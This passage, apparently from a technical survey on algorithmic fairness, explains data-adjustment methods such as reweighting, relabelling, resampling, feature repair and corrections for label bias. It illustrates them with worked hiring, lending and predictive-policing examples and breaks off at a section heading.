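The same idea works without groups, as long as the firm knows each person's chance $c_i$ of being in the sample. It then uses the inverse-probability weight, $1/c_i$. If the population is 100,000, members of the first group had a 1.6% chance of being in the sample, so each respondent stands for 62.5 people. Members of the second had a 0.4% chance, so each stands for 250. For a population of $N$ people with answers $y_i$, the estimated mean is

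$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{c_i}$$

Person $i$ adds $y_i/c_i$ to the sum with probability $c_i$ and nothing otherwise, so their expected contribution is $y_i$ and the bias is zero. Weighting makes the result less precise, because three quarters of the weighted yes answers come from only 200 respondents. Chance typically moves the result by about 1.9 points instead of 1.4.

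### Making the label independent of the protected attribute

Now suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, 500 in each of two groups, and wants to train a classifier to screen new ones. It hired 300 people from group 1 and 100 from group 2, so the hiring rates are 60% and 20%. The records include everyone who applied, so there is no sampling bias to correct. Every population weight is 1, and the gap of 40 percentage points is the actual difference between the groups' hiring rates.

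To remove the gap, the employer has to change what the data describes. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) sets out several ways to do this, all of which keep the overall hiring rate at 40%, on the reasoning that an employer or a bank often has a fixed number of places or loans to give. The target is therefore 200 hired and 300 not hired in each group.

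**Relabelling**, which they call "massaging", changes the recorded outcomes. The employer first trains a model on the original records to score each applicant's chance of being hired. It then takes the highest-scoring rejected people in group 2 and marks them as hired, and takes the lowest-scoring hired people in group 1 and marks them as rejected. Each such pair closes the gap by 1/500 + 1/500, or 0.4 points, so the number of pairs is

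$$M = \text{gap} \times \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2} = 0.4 \times \frac{500 \times 500}{1000} = 100$$

This changes the labels on 200 records, a fifth of the total. Kamiran and Calders prove that this is the minimum if the overall hiring rate has to stay the same. They choose borderline cases because changing those should reduce the classifier's accuracy least. Even so, 100 people who got the job are now recorded as not getting it.

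**Reweighting** (in their spelling, "reweighing") leaves the labels alone. Each record gets a weight equal to the share its category would have if $A$ and $Y$ were independent, divided by the share it actually has:

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

For hired people in group 1, this is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67.

| | Group 1, hired | Group 1, not hired | Group 2, hired | Group 2, not hired |
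|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Weight | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Weighted count | 200 | 300 | 200 | 300 |

The weighted hiring rate is 40% in both groups. The weights change how much each of the classifier's mistakes counts. Suppose eight applicants from group 2 have identical features and the employer hired three of them. Without weights, the classifier makes fewer mistakes by rejecting all eight. With weights, rejecting them gives a weighted error of 3 × 2 = 6 and approving them gives 5 × 0.75 = 3.75, so the classifier approves them.

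In both the survey and the hiring table, the weight is the share the analyst wants divided by the share in the data. The polling firm can look up the wanted share in a census, but the employer gets it from the rule that $A$ and $Y$ should be independent, and nothing in the records shows that fair hiring would have produced 40% in each group. *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues, 2023) blurs this distinction by describing the weight as a population proportion divided by a sampling proportion while using the formula for independence.

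Sometimes an analyst has factual grounds for assuming independence. Kamiran and Calders imagine researchers who survey hospitals in different regions with vague questions such as whether a patient is anxious. If one region reports far more anxiety, the likeliest explanation may be that its researcher says yes more readily, and then removing the gap between regions brings the data closer to the truth. Their other examples are different. In one, a bank uses ethnicity as a stand-in for whether an applicant's family could help with the mortgage, which the bank can't observe. The recorded gap may then be real, and the reason for removing it is that using ethnicity in this way is illegal. (An analyst with an explicit model of how the labels went wrong can derive different weights from it.)

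### Resampling and synthetic records

For training procedures that can't use weights, the employer can build a new dataset in which each category has the target size. Uniform sampling picks records at random within each category, so the employer would draw 200 of the 300 people hired from group 1 and duplicate random records from the 100 people hired from group 2 until there were 200. Preferential sampling again scores the applicants first, then duplicates or drops those closest to the line between hired and rejected. Kamiran and Calders reason that discrimination is most likely to have changed the outcomes of these borderline applicants.

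*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) compares reweighting with uniform and preferential resampling, but it describes uniform resampling as a different operation, in which underrepresented groups are enlarged until all groups are equally frequent. The groups in the hiring table are already the same size, so equalising them would leave the 40-point gap unchanged.

An exact copy adds no new combination of features, and a flexible model may just memorise it. The best-known alternative is SMOTE, a method from 2002 that creates synthetic records. It takes a record $x$, picks one of its nearest neighbours $x'$ in the same category, and places a new record at a random point between them:

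$$x_{\text{new}} = x + u\,(x' - x), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

SMOTE creates fictional records between similar real ones. If one hired applicant has four years of experience and a test score of 70, and a similar one has six years and a score of 80, the halfway point is a fictional applicant with five years and a score of 75, whom the employer also counts as hired. SMOTE was designed for rare outcomes in general. To use it on the hiring table, the employer would generate 100 hired members of group 2 in place of 100 duplicates. The new records vary more than copies, but they come entirely from the same 100 people, and using them assumes that the employer would have hired anyone who fell between two people it hired.

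### Proxies, and why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

It would be simpler to delete the column that records $A$, which Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2024), in *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, call "fairness through unawareness". But other features can act as proxies for $A$, as browsing histories do for gender. Kamiran and Calders measured how much deletion achieves by training decision trees on four datasets with and without the protected attribute. The gaps in positive predictions, in percentage points, were:

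| Data | With $A$ | Without $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| German credit records | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| US census, income | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| Violent crime in US communities | 40.1 | 38.1 |
| Dutch census, occupation | 34.9 | 17.9 |

Deleting $A$ made much difference only in the Dutch data, and even there half of the gap remained. Kamiran and Calders call this persistence of the gap the redlining effect, after the practice of refusing services to certain neighbourhoods in order to refuse them to the people who lived there. They also tried deleting the features most correlated with $A$, one after another. This shrank the gap but also lowered accuracy, and almost every combination of classifier and data adjustment they tested gave a better trade-off.

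*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposes measuring the strength of the proxies in a dataset by training a model to guess $A$ from the other features and computing its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups. Guessing without the features gives 50%. Suppose a classifier that doesn't use $A$ approves 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. Anyone who guesses "group 1" for each approved person and "group 2" for everyone else will be wrong about 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, for a balanced error rate of 30%. So a gap in approvals always means that the features reveal something about group membership, and if no model can do better than 50%, no classifier using those features can have a gap. It is hard to show that no model can, because an auditor who tries a weak one may miss a subtle combination of proxies that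 a stronger classifier would later find.

### Repairing the features

Feldman and colleagues remove the proxies by editing the features. Their method preserves each person's rank within their own group and changes the values so that both groups have the same distribution. In their invented example, men's scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, average 400 with a standard deviation of 50, and women's average 550 with a standard deviation of 100. The repaired scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75 in both groups. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both now get 625. The repaired scores still distinguish strong candidates from weak ones within each group but no longer help predict a candidate's sex.

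A partial repair moves each value part of the way towards its fully repaired value. If $x$ is the original value, $\bar{x}$ the fully repaired one and $\lambda$ the amount of repair, the new value is $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda\bar{x}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the man's score becomes 562.5 and the woman's 687.5. This lets the user decide how much accuracy to give up, and the loss varies a lot between datasets. On the US census data, full repair lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, it lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

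The published method works only on numerical features. It repairs each feature separately, so a combination of features can still reveal the group, for example if two features rise together in one group but not in the other.

Feature repair leaves the labels unchanged, so it cannot reduce a gap measured in them. In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) measured the gap in the labels of the adjusted census data. They report that reweighting cut it from 19.5 points to zero, while feature repair left it at 19.5. They take this as a sign that feature repair is too weak, but no method that edits only features could have changed this gap.

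### Why practitioners like data adjustment

Reweighting takes one pass through the data to count four categories. It needs no tuning, and the employer can then train whatever model it had planned to use. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes reweighting as effectively independent of the model, provided that the model can use weights. Resampling also works with models that can't. Methods that build fairness into the training procedure often work for only one kind of model, and Kamiran and Calders point out that if that kind suits the data badly, its fair version will also suit the data badly.

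The employer also needs to know $A$ only for the past applicants in its training data. A method that corrects the classifier's outputs by setting a separate cut-off for each group has to know the group of every new applicant and treat them differently because of it, which may be illegal. (Feature repair shares this drawback if the employer wants to repair new applicants' records too.)

*FairReweighing* (2025) extends reweighing from yes-or-no labels to numerical outcomes. Because these outcomes have no categories to count, it calculates the weights from estimated densities.

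### From the training table to new people

All of these methods assume, as Kamiran and Calders do openly, that a classifier trained on data without a gap will probably make predictions without one. This assumption is reasonable, but it can fail completely, even for the people in the training data.

Suppose the only useful feature in the hiring records is a referral from someone in the industry. Half of group 1 have one, and the employer hired 225 of those 250 people. Nobody in group 2 has one. Among the 750 applicants without a referral, the employer hired 75 from group 1 and 100 from group 2. After reweighting, the totals are:

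| | Weight of hired | Weight of not hired |
|---|---|---|
| With a referral | 150 | 37.5 |
| Without a referral | 250 | 562.5 |

The rule with the lowest total weighted error is to approve everyone with a referral and refuse everyone else. The classifier therefore approves 50% of group 1 and nobody in group 2. It does not use $A$ as an input, and it was trained on data in which the two groups had equal hiring rates, yet the gap between its approval rates is larger than the gap between the employer's hiring rates. The weights changed the error totals, but not enough to change either decision.

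Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, give a formula for what goes wrong. A group's share of positive predictions equals its share of positive labels, plus the share of the group who are false positives ($f^+$), minus the share who are false negatives ($f^-$). Subtracting one group from the other gives

$$\text{gap in predictions} = \text{gap in labels} + (f_1^+ - f_1^-) - (f_2^+ - f_2^-)$$

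Data adjustment sets the gap in labels to zero but does not control prediction errors, which can still create a gap in predictions. In the reweighted table, 7.5% of group 1 are false positives and 10% are false negatives, compared with 0% and 40% of group 2. The gap in predictions is therefore 0 + (−2.5) − (−40) = 37.5 points. Among actual applicants, to whom the weights do not apply, it is 50 points.

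Zhang and colleagues tested this on an artificial population modelled on US census data, with a true gap of 13 points between men and women. With 10,000 training records, relabelling reduced the gap in the data to almost nothing, but a decision tree trained on those data still had a gap of 6.1 points. Randomly flipping some of its predictions to even out the errors reduced this to 1.3 points. After feature repair, the gap was 10.7 points even with the same flipping. They attribute this to training the tree on repaired features and then applying it to people whose features had not been repaired.

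Weighting the training records may have little effect on a very flexible model if it fits every record perfectly, because it then makes no errors for the weights to penalise. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a toolkit for fairness methods, shows that common models, including random forests, can reach zero training error on standard datasets with default settings. A well-known method for enforcing fairness during training also fails when training error is zero, for a similar reason.

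Data adjustment usually reduces measured bias. Kamiran and Calders tested their classifiers on held-out, unadjusted records. On the census data, preferential sampling cut the gap of one nearest-neighbour classifier from 17.9 points to 0.1. For a decision tree, it cut the gap from 16.5 points to 3.3, and accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 84.3%.

*Debiasing classifiers* (Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues, 2020) gives a more sceptical assessment of reweighting and two methods that correct a classifier's outputs. It tested them in nine experiments, each with its own dataset, and repeated each experiment on 100 different divisions of the data into training and test sets. None of the three methods worked consistently. In four experiments, none of them reached the best possible fairness on the test data. In nearly all nine, the results varied widely, and the "debiased" classifier was less fair than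 the original in many divisions, so a developer who tried only one division could have been misled. This was a harsh test of reweighting, however, because none of the experiments measured demographic parity, which reweighting is designed to achieve.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute much of the variation to small groups, and they confirmed in simulations that it grows as a group's share of the data shrinks. They suggest adjusting the data only partially, with weights of $(1-\lambda) + \lambda w$. For the hiring table, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives weighted hiring rates of 50% and 30%, which halves the gap. In 12 of their 27 combinations of experiment and method, a partial correction produced fairer classifiers on test data than a full one.

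Newer tests of reweighting mostly find a partial improvement. Hastings Blow and colleagues tried it on five kinds of model and saw a clear effect mainly in decision trees, where it removed the gaps in error rates but not the gap in positive predictions. Oldfield and colleagues, using logistic regression on the census data, found that reweighting narrowed the gap in predictions at most cut-offs, with similar accuracy. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), reweighting made most of the simulated classifiers slightly fairer. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues report the most favourable result in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026). Across 3,000 simulated datasets, reweighting narrowed the gaps in both positive predictions and false negative rates, though partly by making predictions worse for one group.

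Existing methods do not formally guarantee that fairness achieved in training will carry over to new data, as Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They derive limits on how much fairness can differ between the training data and new data. A more direct check for a particular classifier is to measure its gap on people who were not in the training data, using their unadjusted records, and to repeat this over many splits of the data.

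## When does adjusting the data recover the right answer?

The employer in the last section hired 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. Suppose it hired everyone its assessors recorded as qualified. The label $Y$ is then the assessors' verdict, and the true outcome $Y^*$ is whether the applicant really was qualified. At least two different situations could have produced the same hiring table.

In the accurate world, the assessors made no mistakes. In the mislabelled world, 60% of both groups were qualified, but the assessors recorded two thirds of the qualified people in group 2 as unqualified. The 500 applicants in group 2 then break down as follows:

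| | Accurate world | Mislabelled world |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, recorded as qualified | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified, recorded as unqualified | 0 | 200 |
| Unqualified, recorded as unqualified | 400 | 200 |

The employer sees only the records, which contain 100 positives and 400 negatives in both worlds. More applicants would not help, and more features usually would not either. If the records show that 15% of group 2 applicants with a certain CV were qualified, the true share could be 15%, or it could be 45% with two thirds of them missed. (If the records showed more than a third for some CV, the assessors could not have missed two thirds of the qualified people with that CV, but a less even pattern of mistakes would still fit.)

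The right correction depends on which world produced the records. In the accurate world, the employer should leave the records alone if it wants to predict who is qualified. In the mislabelled world, it can give each positive record in group 2 a weight of 6, which makes 600 weighted positives against 400 negatives and restores the true rate of 60%. Kamiran and Calders' weights give both groups a rate of 40%, which doesn't match the true pair of rates in either world.

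### Two opposed assumptions

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision-maker cares about, from the observed space, which contains the available measurements. A university may want students who persevere towards a goal, but it can only collect measurements such as their answers to a questionnaire. Nobody can observe the construct space, so any claim about how well the measurements reflect it is an assumption.

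Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about how data relate to the traits being measured. "What you see is what you get" means that measured differences between people are very close to the real differences. "We're all equal" means that the groups are alike in the real traits, so any gap between them in the data must come from how the data were produced. Friedler and colleagues show that a procedure needs the first assumption to guarantee similar treatment for people who really are similar. Methods that remove gaps between groups rely on the second.

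*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives simpler, exact versions of the two assumptions. For the label, they are $Y = Y^*$ and $Y^* \perp A$. In its example, members of one group are much more likely than others to be arrested for the same crime. If the groups reoffend equally often, a model trained on arrests will learn a difference that doesn't exist. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two assumptions contradict each other once the records show a gap between groups. They can also both be false, as they would be if the true rates behind the hiring table were 60% and 35%.

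Economists who study discrimination make a similar distinction. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) describes two families of models. In one, groups differ in qualifications for outside reasons, such as past discrimination. In the other, groups start out alike but come to behave differently because of what people believe about each other. For example, members of group 2 have less reason to train if they expect employers to reject them. The assessors' records could then be accurate even though the groups were once equal, so whether "we're all equal" is true may depend on when someone measures the groups.

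### A model of faulty records

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked what an employer can do if the groups really are equal and the records of one group are faulty. They assume that there is a best classifier, the one that makes the fewest mistakes about the true outcome given the available features, and that it approves the same share of each group. It is wrong about any given person with probability $\eta$, which is below one half and the same for everybody. The two groups therefore have equal base rates. Group 1's records are accurate, while group 2's have one or both of these faults:

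- **Under-representation:** each qualified person in group 2 stays in the data only with probability $\beta$.
- **Label bias:** each qualified person in group 2 gets a negative label with probability $\nu$. In the mislabelled world, $\nu$ is 2/3.

Whether a fault affects a particular qualified person is pure chance and has nothing to do with their other features.

Suppose the best classifier would approve 90 people in group 2 and be wrong about a third of them, so that 60 are qualified and 30 are not. If only a third of the qualified people stay in the data, the records contain 20 qualified and 30 unqualified people from these 90. A classifier trained on the records makes fewer mistakes on them by refusing all 50, and it ends up refusing everyone in group 2. If the best classifier never made mistakes, losing qualified people from the data would do no harm, because everyone left whom it would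 approve would still be qualified. Label bias can do harm even then, because it puts negative labels on people the best classifier would approve.

### What the weights do to decisions

Against under-representation, Blum and Stangl give each qualified person in group 2 a weight of $1/\beta$. In the example this is 3, which turns the 20 back into 60. Against label bias, they choose the weight that makes group 2's weighted rate equal to group 1's base rate, $p_1$:

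$$w = \frac{1 - p_1(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-p_1)} = \frac{1 - 0.6 \times \frac{1}{3}}{\frac{1}{3} \times 0.4} = 6$$

The employer can work out $\beta$ or $\nu$ by comparing the two groups' recorded rates, but only if it already knows that the true rates are equal and which of the two faults is present.

A flexible model approves people with given features if their positive records outweigh their negative ones. For any set of weights, one can therefore calculate how likely an applicant must really be to be qualified before the model approves them. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the right cut-off is 50% for everyone. The hiring table gives these cut-offs:

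| Training data | Group 1, either world | Group 2, accurate world | Group 2, mislabelled world |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 50% | 50% | Nobody approved |
| Kamiran and Calders' weights | 69% | 27% | 82% |
| Weight of 6 on group 2's positives | 50% | 14% | 43% |

An employer that wrongly trusts its records refuses everyone in group 2, while one that wrongly distrusts them approves people in group 2 who have only a 14% chance of being qualified. Kamiran and Calders' weights avoid both extremes but never give the right cut-offs. When the records are mislabelled, an employer using the weights still holds group 2 to a higher standard than group 1.

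Even in the mislabelled world, the weight of 6 produces a cut-off of 43% rather than 50%. It restores the group's overall rate, but the 200 mislabelled people still count as negatives. A weight of 5 would put the cut-off at exactly 50%, but the weighted rate would then be about 56%. The difference between the two cut-offs doesn't matter in Blum and Stangl's model, where everyone's chance of being qualified is either $\eta$ or $1-\eta$ and the cut-off only has to fall between the two. It would change some decisions in real data, where many people have chances near one half.

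### Recovery through equal opportunity

Blum and Stangl's main result is about a different correction. The employer leaves the faulty records as they are and picks the most accurate classifier among those with equal true positive rates, measuring both accuracy and those rates on the faulty records. Under certain conditions, this gives exactly the best classifier for the true outcomes, without the employer needing to know $\beta$ or $\nu$.

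This works only if the best classifier passes the equal opportunity test on the faulty records and no other classifier that passes looks more accurate on them. The best classifier does pass, because both faults affect qualified people at random. Those who keep their positive labels are a random sample of all the qualified people in group 2, so the classifier approves about the same share of them. In the mislabelled world, if it approves 80% of the 300 qualified people, it also approves about 80% of the 100 whom the assessors recognised.

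The main threat is still the rule that refuses everyone in group 2. Equal opportunity makes this rule expensive, because the employer would have to refuse everyone in group 1 as well, and group 1's accurate records would count that as a great many mistakes. Let $r$ be group 2's share of the population, and let $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ be the chances that qualified and unqualified members of group 2 stay in the data. The best classifier beats refusing everybody if

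$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_-\big] > 0$$

A similar inequality rules out approving everybody. In the mislabelled world, with groups of equal size and nobody missing, the condition reduces to $\eta < 1/4$. If the best classifier is wrong more often than that, the employer refuses everyone in both groups. The method can tolerate more error when group 1 is larger. If group 2 is at most a quarter of the population, the method works for any $\eta$ below 1/3, however severe the faults are, as long as some positives remain.

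In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also showed that the method still works when the best classifier's error rate varies from person to person, provided it stays below a limit under one half. But if the same faults act on the data repeatedly, recovery usually becomes impossible after enough rounds.

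### Why other corrections fail

The other corrections recover the best classifier in fewer cases:

| Correction | Under-representation | Label bias | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions above | Yes, under the conditions above | Yes, under the conditions above |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same conditions | No | No |
| Blum and Stangl's reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
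| Demographic parity | No | Yes, under the same conditions | No |

Equalized odds fails under label bias because it also compares false positive rates. Suppose the best classifier makes no mistakes about who is qualified in the mislabelled world. It approves the 300 qualified people in group 2, but 200 of them have negative labels. Its apparent false positive rate is therefore 200 out of the 400 people in group 2 with negative labels, or 50%, compared with zero in group 1. An employer who must satisfy equalized odds therefore can't use the best classifier.

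Demographic parity fails with under-representation because the missing people change the approval rate. If a perfect classifier would approve 50 of 100 people in group 2, and half of those 50 are missing from the data, it approves only 25 of the remaining 75. It then approves a third of group 2 but half of group 1, which violates demographic parity.

Blum and Stangl appear to be mistaken in saying that demographic parity has similar trouble with label bias. Changing labels doesn't change anyone's features, so the best classifier still approves equal shares of both groups. When label bias is the only fault, Sharma and Deshpande's exact conditions for demographic parity reduce to those for equal opportunity. The conditions also allow recovery in some cases of under-representation, because Sharma and Deshpande calculate approval rates over the original population instead of the depleted data,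 as an employer could if it had kept every application.

Reweighting can fail when the two faults offset each other in the recorded rate of positive labels. Suppose 200 of 800 people in group 2 are qualified, the same 25% as in group 1. Two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data, which leaves 200, and half of the qualified people have negative labels. The data then contain 400 people, 100 of them with positive labels. The recorded rate is still 25%, so the reweighting formula changes nothing, and an auditor who checked only the group rates would find no problem. But half of the people with good features have negative labels, so a classifier trained on these records does equally well by approving everyone with good features or by refusing everyone in the group. If the faults were slightly worse, it would refuse everyone.

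These theorems assume unlimited data, equal base rates and faults that occur at random. The last assumption is probably the least realistic, since a prejudiced assessor may still recognise outstanding candidates but overlook good ones. The people labelled positive are then the strongest in their group, so the true positive rate measured on them is too high. Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that such simple models cannot faithfully represent the historical and social biases in real data.

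### Weights from a theory of the labeller

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness criterion, such as demographic parity, and that the labeller tries to be accurate but has a bias of a certain size. The recorded labels are then as close to the true ones as that amount of bias allows. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

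Under this assumption, for demographic parity, the true odds of a positive label equal the recorded odds times a constant for each group. Weighting the records by these constants is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people. To find the constants, the algorithm trains a classifier, measures how far it is from meeting the fairness criterion, adjusts the weights and trains again.

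On the hiring table, with no other features, the assumption taken literally implies a true rate of 38% in both groups. The recorded odds are 1.5 for group 1 and 0.25 for group 2, and the smallest distortion that could have produced them would have helped group 1 and harmed group 2. The algorithm can give a different answer because it changes the weights only in the groups that the user marks as protected. If the user marks only group 2, it arrives at a relative weight of 6 and a rate of 60%. Both calculations use the same records, so the results differ only because of what the user assumes about the labeller.

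Jiang and Nachum tested their method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits whose true labels are known. They changed 20% of the training labels to "2" and trained classifiers to recognise the digits. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 88.2% with ordinary training, 96.2% with their method, and 97.9% with training on the true labels. This is strong evidence that the weights can undo a known kind of corruption. But they also gave the method the correct share of 2s, a tenth of the images. An employer doesn't know the true share of qualified applicants. Jiang and Nachum also tested the method on five standard fairness datasets, but nobody knows the unbiased labels for these, so they could show only that the measured gaps got smaller.

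### Meeting a criterion without finding the best classifier

An employer might settle for less than the best classifier and ask only that a criterion it has met on faulty records also be met in reality. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, worked out when this happens for decisions that apply a cut-off to a score:

| Error in the records | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
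|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualified people in the disadvantaged group have negative labels | Still met | Still met | Violated |
| Some unqualified people in the advantaged group have positive labels | Still met | Generally violated | Still met |
| The disadvantaged group's scores are too low | Generally violated | Generally violated | Generally violated |

A criterion still works if the error doesn't affect the data it uses. Selection rates don't depend on labels, so wrong labels don't affect them. True positive rates need only a representative sample of qualified people. The people labeled qualified still provide one when some qualified people are mislabeled at random, but not when unqualified people are labeled qualified. Scores that are too low can affect all three criteria, although the true positive rate is unaffected if only unqualified people's scores are wrong.

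Decisions can meet the criterion and still be poor. When qualified people in the disadvantaged group have negative labels, the cut-offs rise for both groups, and under equal selection rates or equal true positive rates this leaves the employer worse off. But the constraint can also prevent a worse outcome. Liao and Naghizadeh took data on credit scores and repayment, treated them as accurate, and then lowered the repayment rates recorded for Black borrowers. Even at fairly low levels of this distortion, a lender maximising its apparent profit would have refused every Black applicant. All the fairness constraints they tried prevented this.

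### When past decisions hide the outcome

A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Its records may mislead even if every label is correct, because its past decisions determined who is in them. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied what happens when a developer equalises true positive rates between groups on such records and then applies the classifier to everyone. They call the remaining gap in those rates residual unfairness.

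Suppose that in both groups the scores of people who would repay are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the past, a bank lent to people who scored above 20 in group 1 and above 60 in group 2. It now wants a classifier that approves 75% of the people who would repay in each group. The known repayers have scores from 20 to 100 in group 1 and from 60 to 100 in group 2, so the bank sets cut-offs of 40 and 70. The true positive rates are equal in the bank's records, but among all applicants who would repay, the bank approves 60% in group 1 and only 30% in group 2.

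The group that faced the stricter rule is again at a disadvantage, because its members had to be unusually strong to get into the data. Kallus and Zhou prove that this happens whenever past decisions gave one group's deserving members sufficiently less benefit of the doubt than the other's.

Inverse-probability weights can correct the problem if every applicant had some chance of being included in the data. Suppose the bank had also lent to a random fifth of the applicants in each group who fell short of its old requirement. Each of them would then count as five people, and the weighted records would show repayers spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. The bank could then see that it needs the same cut-off for both groups. Under a strict rule, the repayment data include nobody in group 2 with a score below 60, and no weight can make up for their absence.

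The weights also have to account for everything that influenced the past decisions. If loan officers relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews, two people with identical records may have had different chances of getting a loan. Another difficulty, which Kallus and Zhou mention, is that some applicants take a loan elsewhere for reasons that may be related to their creditworthiness.

They applied the method to Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York police programme notorious for targeting minorities. Using records of people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, they trained a model to decide whom the police should search, and adjusted it so that it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. After reweighting the records to match the racial make-up of each police precinct, they estimated that the model would target 20% of innocent white Hispanic people, 14% to 15% of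 innocent Black people and 11% of innocent white people in the city as a whole.

These estimates assume that people the police stopped resemble other residents of the same race and precinct in every other feature the model uses. That is a strong assumption, because those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion, and most residents would never have given officers such reasons. The estimates are therefore better evidence that equal rates among stopped people need not hold across the city than of how large the gaps are.

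### Feedback in predictive policing

A system that keeps learning from its own decisions can make the problem worse over time. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that sends patrols to the places where police have recorded the most crime. They modelled the software as an urn of coloured balls, for a city with two districts and one officer.

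Each red ball stands for a crime recorded in district A, and each black ball for one recorded in district B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random from the urn, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that district's colour. Crime in the other district goes unrecorded that day.

If both districts have the same crime rate, half of the patrols should go to each. Instead, each district's share settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and chance in the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

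If the crime rates differ even slightly, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. When B has half of the balls, it can expect 52.4% of the new ones, which is also its true share of the crime. But B's larger share of the balls then brings it more patrols, and when it has 90% of the balls, it can expect 90.8% of the new ones. B's expected share of the new balls is always higher than its current share, so its share rises towards 100%.

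The remedy is again to weight each record by the inverse of its chance of being collected. Suppose the software sends the officer to A on 900 of 1,000 days and to B on the rest. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. Dividing by the patrol probabilities gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 11/0.1 = 110, which match the true ratio of 10 to 11. Ensign and colleagues get the same ratio by discarding records at random. They keep each crime found in A with a probability of 10% and each crime found in B with a probability of 90%, which leaves about 9 crimes in A and 9.9 in B. They prove that with this change the urn converges to the true ratio. The correction works because the software sets the patrol probabilities, so they are known exactly, whereas a bank has to estimate how its loan officers made their decisions.

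Police also learn of crimes from residents, whose reports don't depend on where the patrols go, so these reports weaken the feedback but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, one of which should get 56.7% of the patrols based on estimated rates of drug use. When the software learned only from crimes that officers discovered, that district ended up with all the patrols. By their formula, giving equal weight to residents' reports lowers its share to about 60%. The correction brought the share close to 56.7% in both cases. It also worked on average in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities were using, although the results varied a lot from run to run.

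All of this assumes that officers record crime at its true rate in the districts they visit. Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime, but officers record every offence they see in A and only half of those they see in B. The corrected system would then settle on sending two thirds of the patrols to A, because its weights account exactly for where officers went but not for the offences they chose not to record.

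## Can a fairness test detect bias in the labels it is computed from?

A classifier that reproduces the prejudice of the employers who produced its labels can pass a test of equal error rates, because the test counts a prediction as a mistake only when it differs from the label $Y$. Ordinary hiring records don't show how often $Y$ differs from the true outcome $Y^*$ in each group, but a field experiment can provide some of that information.

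### An experiment with fictitious résumés

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an experiment on age discrimination that Neumark, Burn and Button published in 2019. The experimenters sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 openings for retail sales, administrative, cleaning and security jobs in 11 American cities. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Résumés for the same opening described comparable skills and experience, and the experimenters assigned details such as knowledge of Spanish at random. They recorded which applicants the employers called back.

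Sariola and colleagues merged the two older age groups. Employers called back 2,505 of 13,401 younger applicants (18.7%) and 3,587 of 25,532 older ones (14.0%), a gap of 4.6 percentage points.

In ordinary records, such a gap could mean that the younger applicants were better qualified. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except age, so without discrimination their callback rates would differ only by chance. This gap is more than ten times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The gap therefore estimates label bias without relying on a theory of how employers think.

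The experiment doesn't show what callback rate both groups should have had. Fair employers might have called back 18.7% of each group, or 14.0%, or some other share. The experiment also doesn't show which applicants lost a callback because of their age.

### How wrong labels distort the gap

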